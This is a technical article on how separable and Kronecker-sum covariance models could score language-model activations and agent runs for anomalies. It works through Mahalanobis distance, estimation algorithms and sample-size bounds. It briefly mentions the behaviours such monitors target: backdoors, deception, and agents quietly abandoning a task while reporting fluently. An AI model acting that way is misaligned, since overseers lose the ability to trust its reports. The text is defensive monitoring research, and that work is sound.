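# Kronecker-sum and separable covariance models for detecting anomalous AI activations and agent runs

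## The detection problem and why covariance is hard to estimate

Separable and Kronecker-sum covariance models describe how the entries of a data table vary together. They keep the description small by using one matrix for the rows and another for the columns. *Kronecker-structured Covariance Models for Multiway Data* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) surveys two decades of work on such models, with applications that include medical imaging, atmospheric science and wireless communication.

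AI systems produce tables of this kind too. The internal state of a language model has a row for each layer, and the record of an agent's run has a row for each step. An overseer may have many examples of acceptable behaviour but few or none of the behaviour that matters most, such as deception or silently abandoning a task. A covariance model fitted to the acceptable examples describes how they vary, so the overseer can flag cases that vary differently. No published study appears to have fitted a Kronecker-sum covariance to language-model activations or agent runs. The case for doing so has three different kinds of support: the statistics, a 2014 study of crowd video, and detectors that use simpler covariances.

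### Activations and agent runs as arrays

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds its output to it. The numbers in the list are activations, and *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) uses the vector of activations at one layer for the final token of the prompt.

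Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, so the activations at the final token alone form a table of 32 rows and 4,096 columns. Such a table is an *array* with m rows and d columns, and each column is a *feature*. Interpretability researchers often use "feature" for a direction with a human-readable meaning, but here it is only a coordinate. The rows differ in scale because, in standard architectures, each layer adds to the residual stream and the vector's norm grows with depth.

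The full record of a response has a third axis, tokens, because every token has its own vector at every layer. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) removes the token axis from this layers × tokens × features block because responses differ in length. For each layer and feature, it keeps the maximum and the 5th and 95th percentiles over the tokens, along with the same two percentiles of the change from one layer to the next. The result is a set of layer-by-feature arrays of fixed size.

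An agent is a language model that repeatedly reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. The sequence of steps is its trajectory. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) record one residual-stream vector per step, at the last prompt token before the agent acts, because every step has this point regardless of what the agent then produces. The vector holds 4,096 numbers for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Stacking the vectors in order gives an array with one row per step. Unlike the number of layers, the number of steps m varies between runs, since one run may take five steps and another thirty. A model of the whole array therefore needs a fixed window of steps or a summary of them. Naagarajan and Streif avoid this choice by scoring each step separately and giving the run the highest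 step score.

### Learning from acceptable cases only

The *reference set* consists of n arrays from behaviour believed to be acceptable. The detector's designer fits a probability distribution, usually a Gaussian, to these arrays without using any examples of failures. Each new array then gets a score that is higher the less likely the array is under this distribution.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". They then fitted a Gaussian using only Alice's easy questions and tested whether it could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) continued this work in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, distinguishing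 an "offline" setting, where the detector also learns from unlabelled test data, from an "online" one, where it has only trusted data. They compare the online setting to a high-stakes deployment in which the overseer has to catch bad behaviour the first time it occurs.

Such a detector finds *anomalies*, cases that are unusual relative to the reference set. A *failure* is behaviour the overseer wants caught. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safety classifiers, which test whether a case is safe, from anomaly detectors, which test whether it is familiar. Harmless text in an unfamiliar language is an anomaly but not a failure. Failures can also look familiar. Most of the failed runs that Naagarajan and Streif collected were omissions, in which the agent stopped early and handed the customer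 over in fluent prose, much as some successful runs end. An anomaly detector is therefore useful only to the extent that failures are also unusual in whatever it measures.

The *false positive rate* is the share of acceptable cases that score above the overseer's chosen threshold. Feng and colleagues allow 1%, and Naagarajan and Streif allow 10% in their main results. The rate chosen on the reference set may not hold afterwards. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) aimed for 10% but measured averages between 12.5% and 15.7% across four models. Their tests were on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off.

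*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random failure scores higher than a random acceptable case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If three failures score 7, 5 and 2 and three acceptable cases score 4, 3 and 1, the failure scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.78. Computing it requires labelled failures, but only for the evaluation. Mallen and colleagues report AUROC because any single threshold would be arbitrary, but note that a real deployment would still have to choose one based on how bad each kind of error would be.

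### A distance that takes correlation into account

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when they rise and fall together. A *covariance matrix*, written Σ, holds the covariance of every pair, with each quantity's own variance on the diagonal. A Gaussian distribution consists of nothing more than a mean μ and a covariance matrix, and the natural score for a new observation x is its squared *Mahalanobis distance*,

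D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

With a single variable, this is the square of the z-score, which is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several variables, it measures squared distance from the mean, scaled by the reference covariance, and a larger distance always means a lower probability density under the Gaussian.

A made-up example with one feature read at two successive layers shows what the correlations contribute. Both readings have mean zero, and the first has variance 5. The second reading equals the first plus an independent contribution with variance 1, which is roughly how a residual stream behaves. The covariance matrix is then [[5, 5], [5, 6]].

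Suppose an input produces the readings (2, −2). Each reading is ordinary on its own, with squared z-scores of 4/5 and 4/6, which sum to about 1.47. But the value has swung from 2 to −2 between two layers that normally differ by about 1, so the squared Mahalanobis distance is 16.8. Under the Gaussian, only about one acceptable input in 4,400 would lie that far out. The readings (2, 2) have the same squared z-scores but a squared Mahalanobis distance of 0.8, so a detector that scores each reading separately by its squared z-score cannot tell the two inputs apart.

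The formula uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, Σ⁻¹, called the *precision matrix*, which in this example is [[1.2, −1], [−1, 1]]. Fan, Liao and Liu (2015), in *An Overview on the Estimation of Large Covariance and Precision Matrices*, explain that the covariance matrix records the correlation between two variables taken by themselves, while the precision matrix records their correlation given all the others. Suppose we add a third layer to the example, whose reading is the second layer's reading plus independent noise of variance 1. The first and third readings have covariance 5, but their entry in the precision matrix is zero, because once the second reading is known, the first gives no further information about the third. A precision matrix can therefore be mostly zeros even when the covariance matrix has none.

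One can also compute the distance by rotating the data into uncorrelated directions (the eigenvectors of Σ), squaring the deviation along each, dividing by the variance in that direction, and adding up the results. In the two-layer example, the variances are about 10.5 and 0.48, and nearly all of the 16.8 comes from the second direction, where acceptable inputs hardly vary. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found the same pattern in an image classifier with 512 features. They used the distance to separate the images the network had been trained to classify from pictures of house numbers. The nine directions with the most variance gave an AUROC of 0.881 by themselves, and the other 503 gave 0.941, slightly more than all 512 together. Language models may differ, but if the result carries over to them, a detector depends most on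 the small variances, which are hard to estimate.

### Counting the entries

A covariance matrix for p quantities is symmetric, so it has p(p + 1)/2 free entries. For the Llama array, p is 32 × 4,096 = 131,072, so the matrix has about 8.59 billion free entries. Storing all p² entries at four bytes each would take about 69 gigabytes.

Reference sets are tiny by comparison. Min and colleagues calibrate on 200 clean examples, and Naagarajan and Streif's main agent corpus has 64 successful runs out of 660. Two hundred arrays contain about 26 million numbers, or one for every 328 unknown entries. The standard estimate is the *sample covariance*, which averages the products of deviations from the mean over the n reference arrays. Each array adds at most one direction of variation, and estimating the mean uses up one, so the estimate covers at most n − 1 directions. With 200 examples, the estimated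 variance is exactly zero in the remaining 130,873 directions. The distance formula would divide by those zeros, and the matrix cannot have an inverse unless n exceeds 131,072.

Some detectors reduce the activations before estimating their covariance. Mallen and colleagues reduced each layer to a single number, the output of a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on that layer), and fitted a Gaussian to these outputs. Keeping even one full layer would still require estimating 8.4 million covariance entries, which takes more than 4,096 examples.

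Even when n exceeds p, the sample covariance performs poorly unless the dimension is negligible next to the sample size, as Ledoit and Wolf (2022) point out in *The Power of (Non-)Linear Shrinking*. Fan and colleagues attribute the poor performance to estimation errors that accumulate over so many free parameters. Inverting the matrix then magnifies these errors. If the 6 in the two-layer example were estimated as 5.5, an error of 8% in one entry, the squared distance of (2, −2) would rise from 16.8 to 32.8. If it were estimated as 5, the matrix would have no inverse.

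### Ignoring correlations, shrinking, or imposing structure

According to *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026), every procedure that works with many variables and few samples has to regularize the covariance or its inverse, accepting some bias in exchange for stability. There are three main ways to do this for activations.

The least demanding approach is to ignore correlations. Naagarajan and Streif divide each feature's deviation by its own standard deviation and combine the results, which requires one variance per feature and no matrix inversion. This misses the (2, −2) case described above, although a good choice of coordinates can recover some of the lost sensitivity. Min and colleagues also ignore the correlations between features, but they apply the method to the change from each layer to the next. In the two-layer example, that change is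 −4, with a standard deviation of 1, so it is easy to detect.

*Shrinkage* keeps the correlations and pulls the noisy estimate toward something simpler. Ledoit and Wolf take a weighted average of the sample covariance and a multiple of the identity matrix, with weights estimated from the data. The result always has an inverse, even when p exceeds n. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes a similar method, a single-layer Mahalanobis baseline that adds a constant to the diagonal of the covariance before inverting it. Min and colleagues use shrinkage to combine one score per layer, a small problem with 28 to 48 layers and 200 examples. For the full array, the ratio of dimensions to examples would be about 655 to 1, and Ledoit and Wolf say in a footnote that their research does not address dimensions vastly larger than the sample. The shrunken matrix would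 still be invertible, but it would assign the same variance to all 130,873 directions that the reference set never covered and hold no information about correlation there.

The remaining option is to *impose structure* by assuming that the true covariance belongs to a family with far fewer free entries. One such family is sparse matrices, in which most covariances are zero. Fan and colleagues review methods that set small estimated entries to zero, but Ledoit and Wolf call the sparsity assumption strong and impossible to verify in practice. Arrays allow a different assumption, because each of their p quantities has two labels, a row and a column. Sharma and colleagues use this structure to compress their arrays with far fewer coefficients, though they estimate a projection and not a covariance. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, separate bases for layers and features need about 1.3 million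 coefficients, while a single projection of the flattened arrays to the same output size would need 52 million.

For covariances, the operation that joins a row matrix to a column matrix is the *Kronecker product*, written A ⊗ B. It replaces each entry of A with a copy of the whole of B multiplied by that entry. Let A be the two-layer matrix from before, [[5, 5], [5, 6]], and let B = [[2, 1], [1, 3]] describe two features. Then A ⊗ B is

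```
10   5  |  10   5
 5  15  |   5  15
--------+--------
10   5  |  12   6
 5  15  |   6  18
```

This is a covariance matrix for the four numbers in a 2 × 2 array whose rows are laid end to end, layer 1 and then layer 2. The covariance between feature a at layer i and feature b at layer j is the layer entry A_ij times the feature entry B_ab. For instance, feature 1 at layer 1 and feature 2 at layer 2 have covariance 5 × 1 = 5. A covariance matrix is separable if one A and one B give all its entries in this way. A Kronecker sum is a matrix of the same size that adds the contributions of the rows and columns instead of multiplying them.

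## Separable covariance: one factor for rows, one for features

A separable covariance has the form Σ = A ⊗ B, where A is an m × m covariance matrix for the rows of the array and B is a d × d covariance matrix for its features. If the array is also Gaussian, it follows the *matrix normal distribution*, which Dawid introduced in 1981. To produce such an array, fill an m × d table Z with independent standard normal numbers, mix its rows with a matrix L, mix its columns with a matrix R, and add a mean array M:

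X = M + L Z Rᵀ.

The row factor is then A = LLᵀ and the feature factor is B = RRᵀ. All the dependence between entries comes from these two rounds of mixing.

### What the two factors can express

As Wang and colleagues point out, every block of A ⊗ B is a multiple of B, so the correlation between any two features is the same at every layer. Likewise, the correlation between any two layers is the same for every feature. With the factors used earlier, A = [[5, 5], [5, 6]] and B = [[2, 1], [1, 3]], the two features have correlation 0.41 at both layers, and the two layers have correlation 0.91 for both features. The correlation between feature 1 at layer 1 and feature 2 at layer 2 is the product of these, 0.37.

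Layers may still differ in scale, because each has its own variance in A. The model therefore allows a residual stream to grow with depth, as long as all features grow in the same proportion. It doesn't allow two features to be correlated in early layers but uncorrelated in late ones. When each layer adds a contribution that is independent of the stream it joins, as in the two-layer example, the covariance is separable only if the features of that contribution covary in the same pattern as those of the stream. Separability is a strong assumption, and statisticians have developed several tests of it.

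The data determine the product A ⊗ B but not the two factors separately. Doubling every entry of A and halving every entry of B leaves the product unchanged, so the ratio between two "layer variances" is meaningful but their absolute size is not. *Existence and uniqueness of the maximum likelihood estimator* (Roś, Bijma and colleagues, 2014) lists ways to fix the scale without restricting the model, such as setting one diagonal entry or one determinant to 1.

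The number of free parameters is therefore m(m + 1)/2 + d(d + 1)/2 − 1. For the Llama array, this comes to 528 + 8,390,656 − 1, or about 8.39 million, nearly all of them in B. This is roughly a thousandth of the number in the unrestricted covariance, so two hundred arrays now supply about three numbers per parameter.

### Scoring an array without the large matrix

Kronecker products multiply factor by factor: (A ⊗ B)(C ⊗ D) = AC ⊗ BD. It follows that the inverse of A ⊗ B is A⁻¹ ⊗ B⁻¹, since multiplying the two gives the identity. Write Y = X − M for the array's deviation from the mean. Substituting the inverse into the squared Mahalanobis distance gives a sum over all pairs of entries,

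D² = Σ (A⁻¹)_ij (B⁻¹)_ab Y_ia Y_jb,

with i and j running over rows and a and b over features. In matrix form, this sum is

D² = tr(B⁻¹ (X − M)ᵀ A⁻¹ (X − M)),

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries. Mayrhofer, Radojičić and Filzmoser (2024), in *Robust Covariance Estimation and Explainable Outlier Detection for Matrix-Valued Data*, use this score to find outliers. They also split it into contributions from rows, columns and single cells, which for activations would indicate the layers or features behind a high score.

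We can also compute D² by *whitening* each axis, which means transforming the data so that its entries become uncorrelated with variance 1. With L and R as above, multiplying Y by L⁻¹ on the left and by R⁻ᵀ (the inverse of Rᵀ) on the right undoes the two rounds of mixing. D² is the sum of the squared entries of the whitened array L⁻¹ Y R⁻ᵀ.

Take the deviation Y = [[2, −2], [−2, 2]], in which both features swing between the layers and do so in opposite directions. For the A above, whitening the rows divides the first row by √5 and replaces the second row by its change from the first:

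```
 2   -2            0.89  -0.89            0.63  -0.85
-2    2    rows:  -4.00   4.00    cols:  -2.83   3.79
```

Whitening the columns then subtracts half of the first column from the second, divides the result by √2.5, and divides the first column by √2. The four squares are 0.40, 0.72, 8.00 and 14.40, which sum to 23.5. Under the Gaussian, about one acceptable array in 10,000 would score that high. Scoring each entry separately, as its squared deviation divided by its variance, gives a total of only 1.2. Most of the difference comes from the jump between layers, and the rest comes from two positively correlated features moving in opposite directions.

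For the Llama array, the procedure needs one 32 × 32 matrix and one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The larger takes 67 megabytes at four bytes per entry, compared with 69 gigabytes for the full covariance. Because the work of factorising a matrix grows with the cube of its size, factorising the larger matrix takes about 33,000 times less work than factorising the full covariance.

### The flip-flop algorithm

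The usual way to estimate A and B is *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the values under which the reference arrays have the highest probability density. No general formula gives the answer directly, because the best A depends on B and the best B depends on A. Wang and colleagues credit Mardia and Goodall with the procedure of alternating between them, and Dutilleul with its analysis. It has the name *flip-flop algorithm*:

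1. Average the n reference arrays to get M, and subtract it from each array to get Y₁, …, Yₙ.
2. Start with B equal to the identity matrix.
3. Update the row factor: A = (1/nd) Σ Yᵢ B⁻¹ Yᵢᵀ.
4. Update the feature factor: B = (1/nm) Σ Yᵢᵀ A⁻¹ Yᵢ.
5. Fix the scale, for instance by dividing A by its largest eigenvalue and multiplying B by the same number. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the product hardly changes.

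Step 3 computes an ordinary sample covariance on whitened data. If B were correct, whitening the features would turn the d columns of each array into independent vectors with covariance A. Two hundred Llama arrays would then provide about 819,000 vectors for estimating a 32 × 32 matrix. Step 4 does the same with rows, but 200 arrays provide only 6,400 rows for estimating B, which is 4,096 × 4,096.

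Stopping after the first update would mean treating the features as uncorrelated. Franks, Oliveira and colleagues (2021), in *Near optimal sample complexity for matrix and tensor normal models*, warn that the resulting estimate can have very high variance, because the columns of one array may be so strongly correlated that together they provide only as much information as a single sample. The later rounds of the flip-flop remove this correlation before averaging.

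Each update maximises the likelihood over one factor while holding the other fixed, so the likelihood never falls. In general, updates like these could end at a local maximum that is not global. *Geodesic Convexity and Covariance Estimation* (Wiesel, 2012) showed that every local maximum is global for the separable model, because the negative log-likelihood is convex along certain curved paths between matrices, though not along straight lines.

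Wang and colleagues also describe a least-squares alternative, which picks the product A ⊗ B closest to the sample covariance in squared error. It needs no iteration, but for Gaussian data it is generally less precise than maximum likelihood, even with many samples. The reference set may also contain unnoticed failures. Mayrhofer and colleagues address such contamination by fitting the factors to a subset of at least half the arrays, chosen to minimize the determinant of the fitted covariance. Outlying arrays tend to enlarge the determinant, so the procedure leaves them out.

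### How many arrays the estimate needs to exist

With too few arrays, the likelihood may have no unique maximum. It can rise without limit as the fitted covariance approaches a matrix with no inverse, or reach its highest value at many different covariances. A detector's score for a new array would then depend on when the fitting algorithm stopped or where it started.

Estimating the mean uses up one of the n arrays, which leaves (n − 1)m independent rows. B is invertible only if there are at least d of these rows, so for 32 × 4,096 arrays, n must be at least 129. In 1999 Dutilleul claimed that the corresponding condition for general dimensions was also sufficient for a unique estimate, and in 2008 Srivastava and colleagues proposed a stricter condition.

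Roś and colleagues found counterexamples to both. The simpler one has two square arrays. Once their mean is subtracted, one is the negative of the other, so together they contain only the information of a single array. For every B there is then an A that reaches the same maximum likelihood, so the data cannot determine which pair is right.

Soloveychik and Trushin (2015), in *Gaussian and Robust Kronecker Product Covariance Estimation*, proved that if n is at least ⌊m/d + d/m⌋ + 2, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, then with probability one a unique estimate exists and the flip-flop converges to it from any starting point. For 32 × 4,096 arrays, d/m is 128 and m/d is under 0.01, so 130 arrays are enough, compared with 131,073 for an unrestricted covariance.

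The figure of 130 is exact. *Existence and Uniqueness of the Kronecker Covariance MLE* (Drton, Kuriki and Hoff, 2020) gives the thresholds for arrays in which one dimension divides the other, as 32 divides 4,096. If the mean is known, an estimate exists with at least 128 arrays and is unique with at least 129. Estimating the mean raises each threshold by one, so with 129 arrays the likelihood has a maximum but it is not unique, and a unique estimate requires 130.

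Derksen and Makam (2020), in *Maximum likelihood estimation for matrix normal models via quiver representations*, settled the question for all dimensions. Let g be the greatest common divisor of m and d, assume a known mean, and compute

q = m² + d² − nmd.

If q is negative, there is a unique estimate. If q is 0 or g², estimates exist, and the estimate is unique if g = 1. For any other q, the likelihood has no upper bound. This rule explains some odd behaviour that Drton and colleagues observed with two arrays of four columns each. The estimate is unique with five rows, many estimates exist with six, none exists with seven, and many exist again with eight. With seven rows, every step of the flip-flop algorithm is well defined, but it never converges.

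Arrays with more rows need fewer examples, because each row is another sample for estimating B. For agent runs with 4,096 features per step, a unique estimate requires 821 runs if the window is five steps long and 138 if it is thirty. The main corpus of Naagarajan and Streif has 64 successful runs, which is too few in both cases.

### How accurate the estimate is

The existence results do not guarantee accurate estimates. Soloveychik and Trushin state that their theorem holds for any continuous distribution and carries no statistical guarantee. At the threshold of 130 Llama arrays, the designer estimates the covariance of 4,096 features from 4,128 independent rows, so B is barely invertible.

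The bounds of Franks and colleagues cover accuracy, and they use a measure that suits a detector. Their *relative spectral error* is the largest proportional error that the estimated precision matrix makes in the squared length of any vector. An error of 0.1 in the feature factor, for example, means that squared distances computed with it are within 10% of the truth in every direction, including those with little variance. For m ≤ d, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the errors in the two factors are of order

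√(m/(nd)) for the rows and √(d/(nm)) for the features.

With 200 Llama arrays, these expressions equal 0.006 for the layer factor, which is easy to estimate, and 0.8 for the feature factor, which is hard. Reducing the second expression to 0.1 takes 12,800 arrays. For an unrestricted covariance, the corresponding expression is √(md/n), and reducing it to 0.1 would take 13.1 million arrays.

These figures are only orders of magnitude, because Franks and colleagues do not specify the theorem's constants. The theorem also applies only when n exceeds a multiple of d/m times a logarithmic term. If that multiple were 1, about 1,540 Llama arrays would be needed. Up to logarithmic factors, no other estimator can do better without further assumptions. The best earlier result, by Tsiligkaridis, Hero and Zhou in 2013, required roughly as many arrays as the larger dimension, here 4,096, and assumed that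 the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance in each factor was bounded by a constant. Franks and colleagues removed both requirements. The second would have been awkward for a detector that relies on directions with very small variance.

A simplified calculation gives more concrete numbers. Suppose the designer knows A exactly and has to estimate only M and B. Standard formulas for the inverse of a Gaussian sample covariance then give the average score of new acceptable arrays, as a multiple of what it would be with the true mean and covariance:

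| Reference arrays (32 × 4,096) | Independent rows for estimating B | Average score of new acceptable arrays, relative to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 4,128 | 135 |
| 200 | 6,368 | 2.8 |
| 500 | 15,968 | 1.35 |
| 1,000 | 31,968 | 1.15 |

A higher threshold would correct the scores if they all rose by the same factor, but the errors differ by direction. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction. With 200 arrays, the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on the eigenvalues of large sample covariances, implies estimated variances from about 0.04 to 3.2. The detector would then give some directions about 25 times the correct weight and others less than a third of it. The most overweighted directions are those with the smallest estimated variances, which contributed most of the detection performance in Kamoi and Kobayashi's image classifier.

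When the arrays have fewer rows in total than features, as with 64 agent runs of thirty steps, the feature factor B cannot be recovered even if the row factor A is known. Franks and colleagues show that one can still estimate A at close to the best possible rate by discarding most of the features and keeping somewhat fewer than nm. An overseer could then learn how the steps of a run covary, but not how the thousands of features do.

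Franks and colleagues also propose a remedy for small samples that keeps all the features. They mix the sample covariance with the identity matrix before running the flip-flop, which in practice adds a multiple of the identity to each update. The estimate then exists for any sample size n. In their simulations, this method was more accurate than a leading sparse method when the precision matrices were dense and had a few dominant directions, but less accurate when the matrices were sparse. It was about 500 times faster on average for 100 × 200 arrays. Their theorems do not cover this method, so the evidence for its accuracy is only empirical.

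### When the true covariance is not separable

All these error rates assume that the true covariance is a single Kronecker product. If it is not, a larger reference set does not remove the error. According to *Core Shrinkage Covariance Estimation for Matrix-variate Data* (Hoff, McCormack and Zhang, 2022), the estimate approaches the separable covariance whose Gaussian is closest to the Gaussian with the true covariance in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. The paper proposes shrinking the sample covariance toward this separable matrix instead of replacing it outright.

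A small change to the two-layer example shows the effect on a detector. Let two independent features both have variance 5 at the first layer. Between the layers, feature 1 changes by an amount with variance 1, as before, while feature 2 changes by an amount with variance 4. No single A can describe both features. With unlimited data, the flip-flop converges to these values:

| | True variance at layer 1 | Fitted | True variance of the change | Fitted |
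|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 5 | 3.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Feature 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 4 | 3 |

Suppose both features are at their means in the first layer and one of them then moves by 4. If feature 1 moves, the squared distance should be 16, but the separable model gives 10.7. If feature 2 moves, the squared distance should be 4, but the model gives 5.3. The detector therefore becomes less sensitive to jumps in feature 1, which are rarer and so better evidence of something unusual, and more sensitive to jumps in feature 2, which are common.

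## Covariance as a sum of several Kronecker products

No single Kronecker product can describe two features that change by different amounts between layers, as in the last example. Two products can:

[[1, 1], [1, 1]] ⊗ [[5, 0], [0, 5]] + [[0, 0], [0, 1]] ⊗ [[1, 0], [0, 4]].

The first product describes what the two layers share, with variance 5 for each feature. The second describes the change at layer 2, with variance 1 for feature 1 and variance 4 for feature 2. The general *sum-of-products* model is

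Σ = A₁ ⊗ B₁ + A₂ ⊗ B₂ + … + A_r ⊗ B_r,

where each A is m × m and each B is d × d. The *separation rank* of a covariance is the smallest r for which this equation holds exactly. It is 1 for a separable covariance and 2 for the example. Van Loan and Pitsianis showed in 1993 that every matrix of the right size has such an expansion, with at most m² or d² terms, whichever is smaller. A covariance for 32 layers therefore never needs more than 1,024 terms, and the model is useful when a few of them come close.

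Much of the literature calls this model a "Kronecker sum". *Kronecker Sum Decompositions of Space-Time Data* (Greenewald, Tsiligkaridis and Hero, 2013) uses the term in its title, and *Covariance Estimation in High Dimensions via Kronecker Product Expansions* (Tsiligkaridis and Hero, 2013) uses it in the text. The operation A ⊕ B = A ⊗ I + I ⊗ B is also called a Kronecker sum, but it is far more restrictive because it has only two terms, each with an identity factor. Wang and colleagues list the two models separately. Other names for separation rank include "Kronecker rank" and "degree-of-separability".

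### Turning the fit into a low-rank problem

To find the best r terms, cut the covariance into m² blocks, one for each pair of layers. Write each d × d block out as a single row, and stack the rows into an m² × d² matrix. For the two-layer example this gives

```
covariance            rearranged
5  0 |  5  0          layers 1,1:   5  0  0  5
0  5 |  0  5          layers 1,2:   5  0  0  5
-----+------          layers 2,1:   5  0  0  5
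5  0 |  6  0          layers 2,2:   6  0  0  9
0  5 |  0  9
```

The blocks of a single product A ⊗ B are all multiples of B, so the rows of the rearranged matrix are all multiples of one list, and the matrix has rank one. A sum of r products becomes a matrix of rank at most r. The rearrangement only moves entries, so it does not change the squared error of an approximation. The best r-term approximation therefore comes from the *singular value decomposition* of the rearranged matrix, which writes it as a sum of rank-one pieces in decreasing order of size. Keeping the first r pieces gives the best approximation of rank at most r.

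Here the sizes (singular values) are 16.26 and 1.60. Folding each piece back into two matrices, with its size included in the layer factor, gives

| | Layer factor A | Feature factor B |
|---|---|---|
| First term | [[7.04, 7.04], [7.04, 10.75]] | [[0.64, 0], [0, 0.77]] |
| Second term | [[0.61, 0.61], [0.61, −1.20]] | [[0.77, 0], [0, −0.64]] |

The terms sum exactly to the covariance. For instance, the variance of feature 2 at layer 2 is 9, with 8.23 from the first term and 0.77 from the second. But both factors of the second term have negative diagonal entries, so neither can be a covariance matrix. The terms differ from the interpretable pair above because the decomposition requires them to be orthogonal.

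The second term matters a great deal for a detector, even though the first accounts for 99% of the sum of squared singular values. The first term alone gives the change in feature 1 a variance of 2.4 instead of the true 1, so a jump of 4 in that feature has a squared distance of 6.7 instead of 16. The maximum-likelihood separable fit gives 10.7. Squared error depends mostly on the large entries of the covariance, while the distance depends most on directions with small variance. Percentages reported in papers have the same limitation. Tsiligkaridis and Hero found that one product captured 95% of the squared size of an Irish wind-speed covariance and 86% of an American one, but these numbers do not show that one product would be enough for a detector.

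### Why a travelling wave needs two terms

A wave that moves across the features from row to row is a simple pattern with separation rank two, as Greenewald and Hero (2014) point out in *Detection of Anomalous Crowd Behavior*. Let θ_a be the position of feature a along the wave, and let c be the distance the wave moves per row. The identity

sin(θ_a − ci) = sin θ_a cos ci − cos θ_a sin ci

splits the wave into two parts, each a function of the feature times a function of the row. If the wave starts at a random phase and has variance 1, the covariance between feature a in row i and feature b in row j is

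cos(c(i − j)) cos(θ_a − θ_b) + sin(c(i − j)) sin(θ_a − θ_b).

The first term alone describes waves that are equally likely to move in either direction, and only the second term contains the direction of travel.

Consider a wave measured at two rows and two features, where the features are a quarter of a wavelength apart and the wave moves a quarter of a wavelength per row. Feature 2 in row 2 then repeats feature 1 in row 1, so their covariance is 1, while feature 1 in row 2 is the negative of feature 2 in row 1. Every entry also has independent noise with variance 0.1. The array [[1, 0], [0, 1]] follows the wave and has a squared distance of 0.95, while [[1, 0], [0, −1]] breaks the pattern and has a squared distance of 20. The best separable model treats all four entries as uncorrelated, so it gives both arrays a squared distance of 1.8.

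The second term here has *antisymmetric* factors, which change sign when two rows or two features are swapped. Symmetric factors could not replace them, because they would force the covariance of feature 1 in row 1 with feature 2 in row 2 to equal that of feature 2 in row 1 with feature 1 in row 2, and here the two are 1 and −1. A layer that reads one feature and writes to another could produce this kind of one-way relation in a language model.

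The model would be easier to interpret if all its factors were *positive semidefinite*, meaning symmetric with no negative variance in any direction, as a covariance matrix must be. *On Separability of Covariance in Multiway Data Analysis* (Song and Hero, 2026) shows that this restriction would exclude most covariances in high dimensions. Even for 2 × 2 arrays, covariances have ten free entries, while sums of such products span only nine dimensions. Finding the best approximation within the restricted family is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case, but standard iterative methods came close in the paper's experiments.

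### Kronecker PCA and how much data it needs

The usual estimator gives up the requirement on the factors. Tsiligkaridis and Hero call their method permuted rank-penalised least squares, and later papers call it Kronecker PCA. It has four steps:

1. Compute the sample covariance and rearrange it.
2. Take the singular value decomposition.
3. Subtract a constant λ/2 from every singular value, and drop the terms whose value falls to zero or below.
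4. Reverse the rearrangement.

The estimate minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the singular values. This penalty removes terms too small to distinguish from sampling noise and shrinks the rest. The designer chooses λ, which determines how many terms remain. In the American wind data, with 228 training arrays of 8 days × 100 stations, the method kept six terms. Its next-day forecasts had 1.9 decibels less error than forecasts from the sample covariance.

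For Gaussian data with separation rank r, the squared error of the estimate is, leaving out constants and a logarithm, of order

r(m² + d²)/n, compared with m²d²/n for the sample covariance.

With 32 layers and 4,096 features, the numerators are 16.8 million per Kronecker term and 17.2 billion for the full covariance. If the true covariance has more than r terms, the error also includes the squared size of the missing ones. A larger r therefore reduces the approximation error but increases the sampling error.

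The faster rate applies only once n exceeds m² + d², which is 16.8 million arrays at this size. For smaller n, the bound uses the square of the ratio (m² + d²)/n. With equal variances and constants again left out, this bound drops below the squared size of the covariance at about 46,000 arrays. With fewer arrays, an estimate could satisfy the bound and still be no better than a matrix of zeros.

Puchkin and Rakhuba (2024), in *Dimension-free Structured Covariance Estimation*, proved a bound for the same estimator in which the dimensions do not appear. The bound uses the *effective rank* of each factor, which is the sum of its variances divided by the largest. A feature factor with one variance of 100 and 4,095 variances of 1 has an effective rank of only 42. The theorem's condition on n then requires at most about 1,400 arrays, compared with more than 8 million if all the variances were equal.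 The result assumes positive semidefinite factors. The travelling wave's covariance has no such expansion, although Puchkin and Rakhuba remark that every symmetric matrix has one.

The improvement hardly helps a detector. Near the minimum n, the bound allows errors about as large as the largest variance, which is 100 here, so it places no useful limit on the error in the 4,095 directions with variance 1. Lowering the bound below 1 would take about 18 million arrays, even with a single term and a layer factor of effective rank 1. The bounds Franks and colleagues proved for a single product are more relevant because they limit the proportional error in every direction.

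### Corrections for noise, stationarity and outliers

Independent noise adds only to the variances on the diagonal of the full matrix, which breaks the pattern in which every block is a multiple of the same B. A single product fitted to noisy data will typically overestimate positive correlations within a row. Greenewald and colleagues correct this by adding a term I ⊗ U, where U is diagonal and holds one noise variance per feature. They ignore the diagonal of the covariance when fitting the products, then set U to make up the missing variance.

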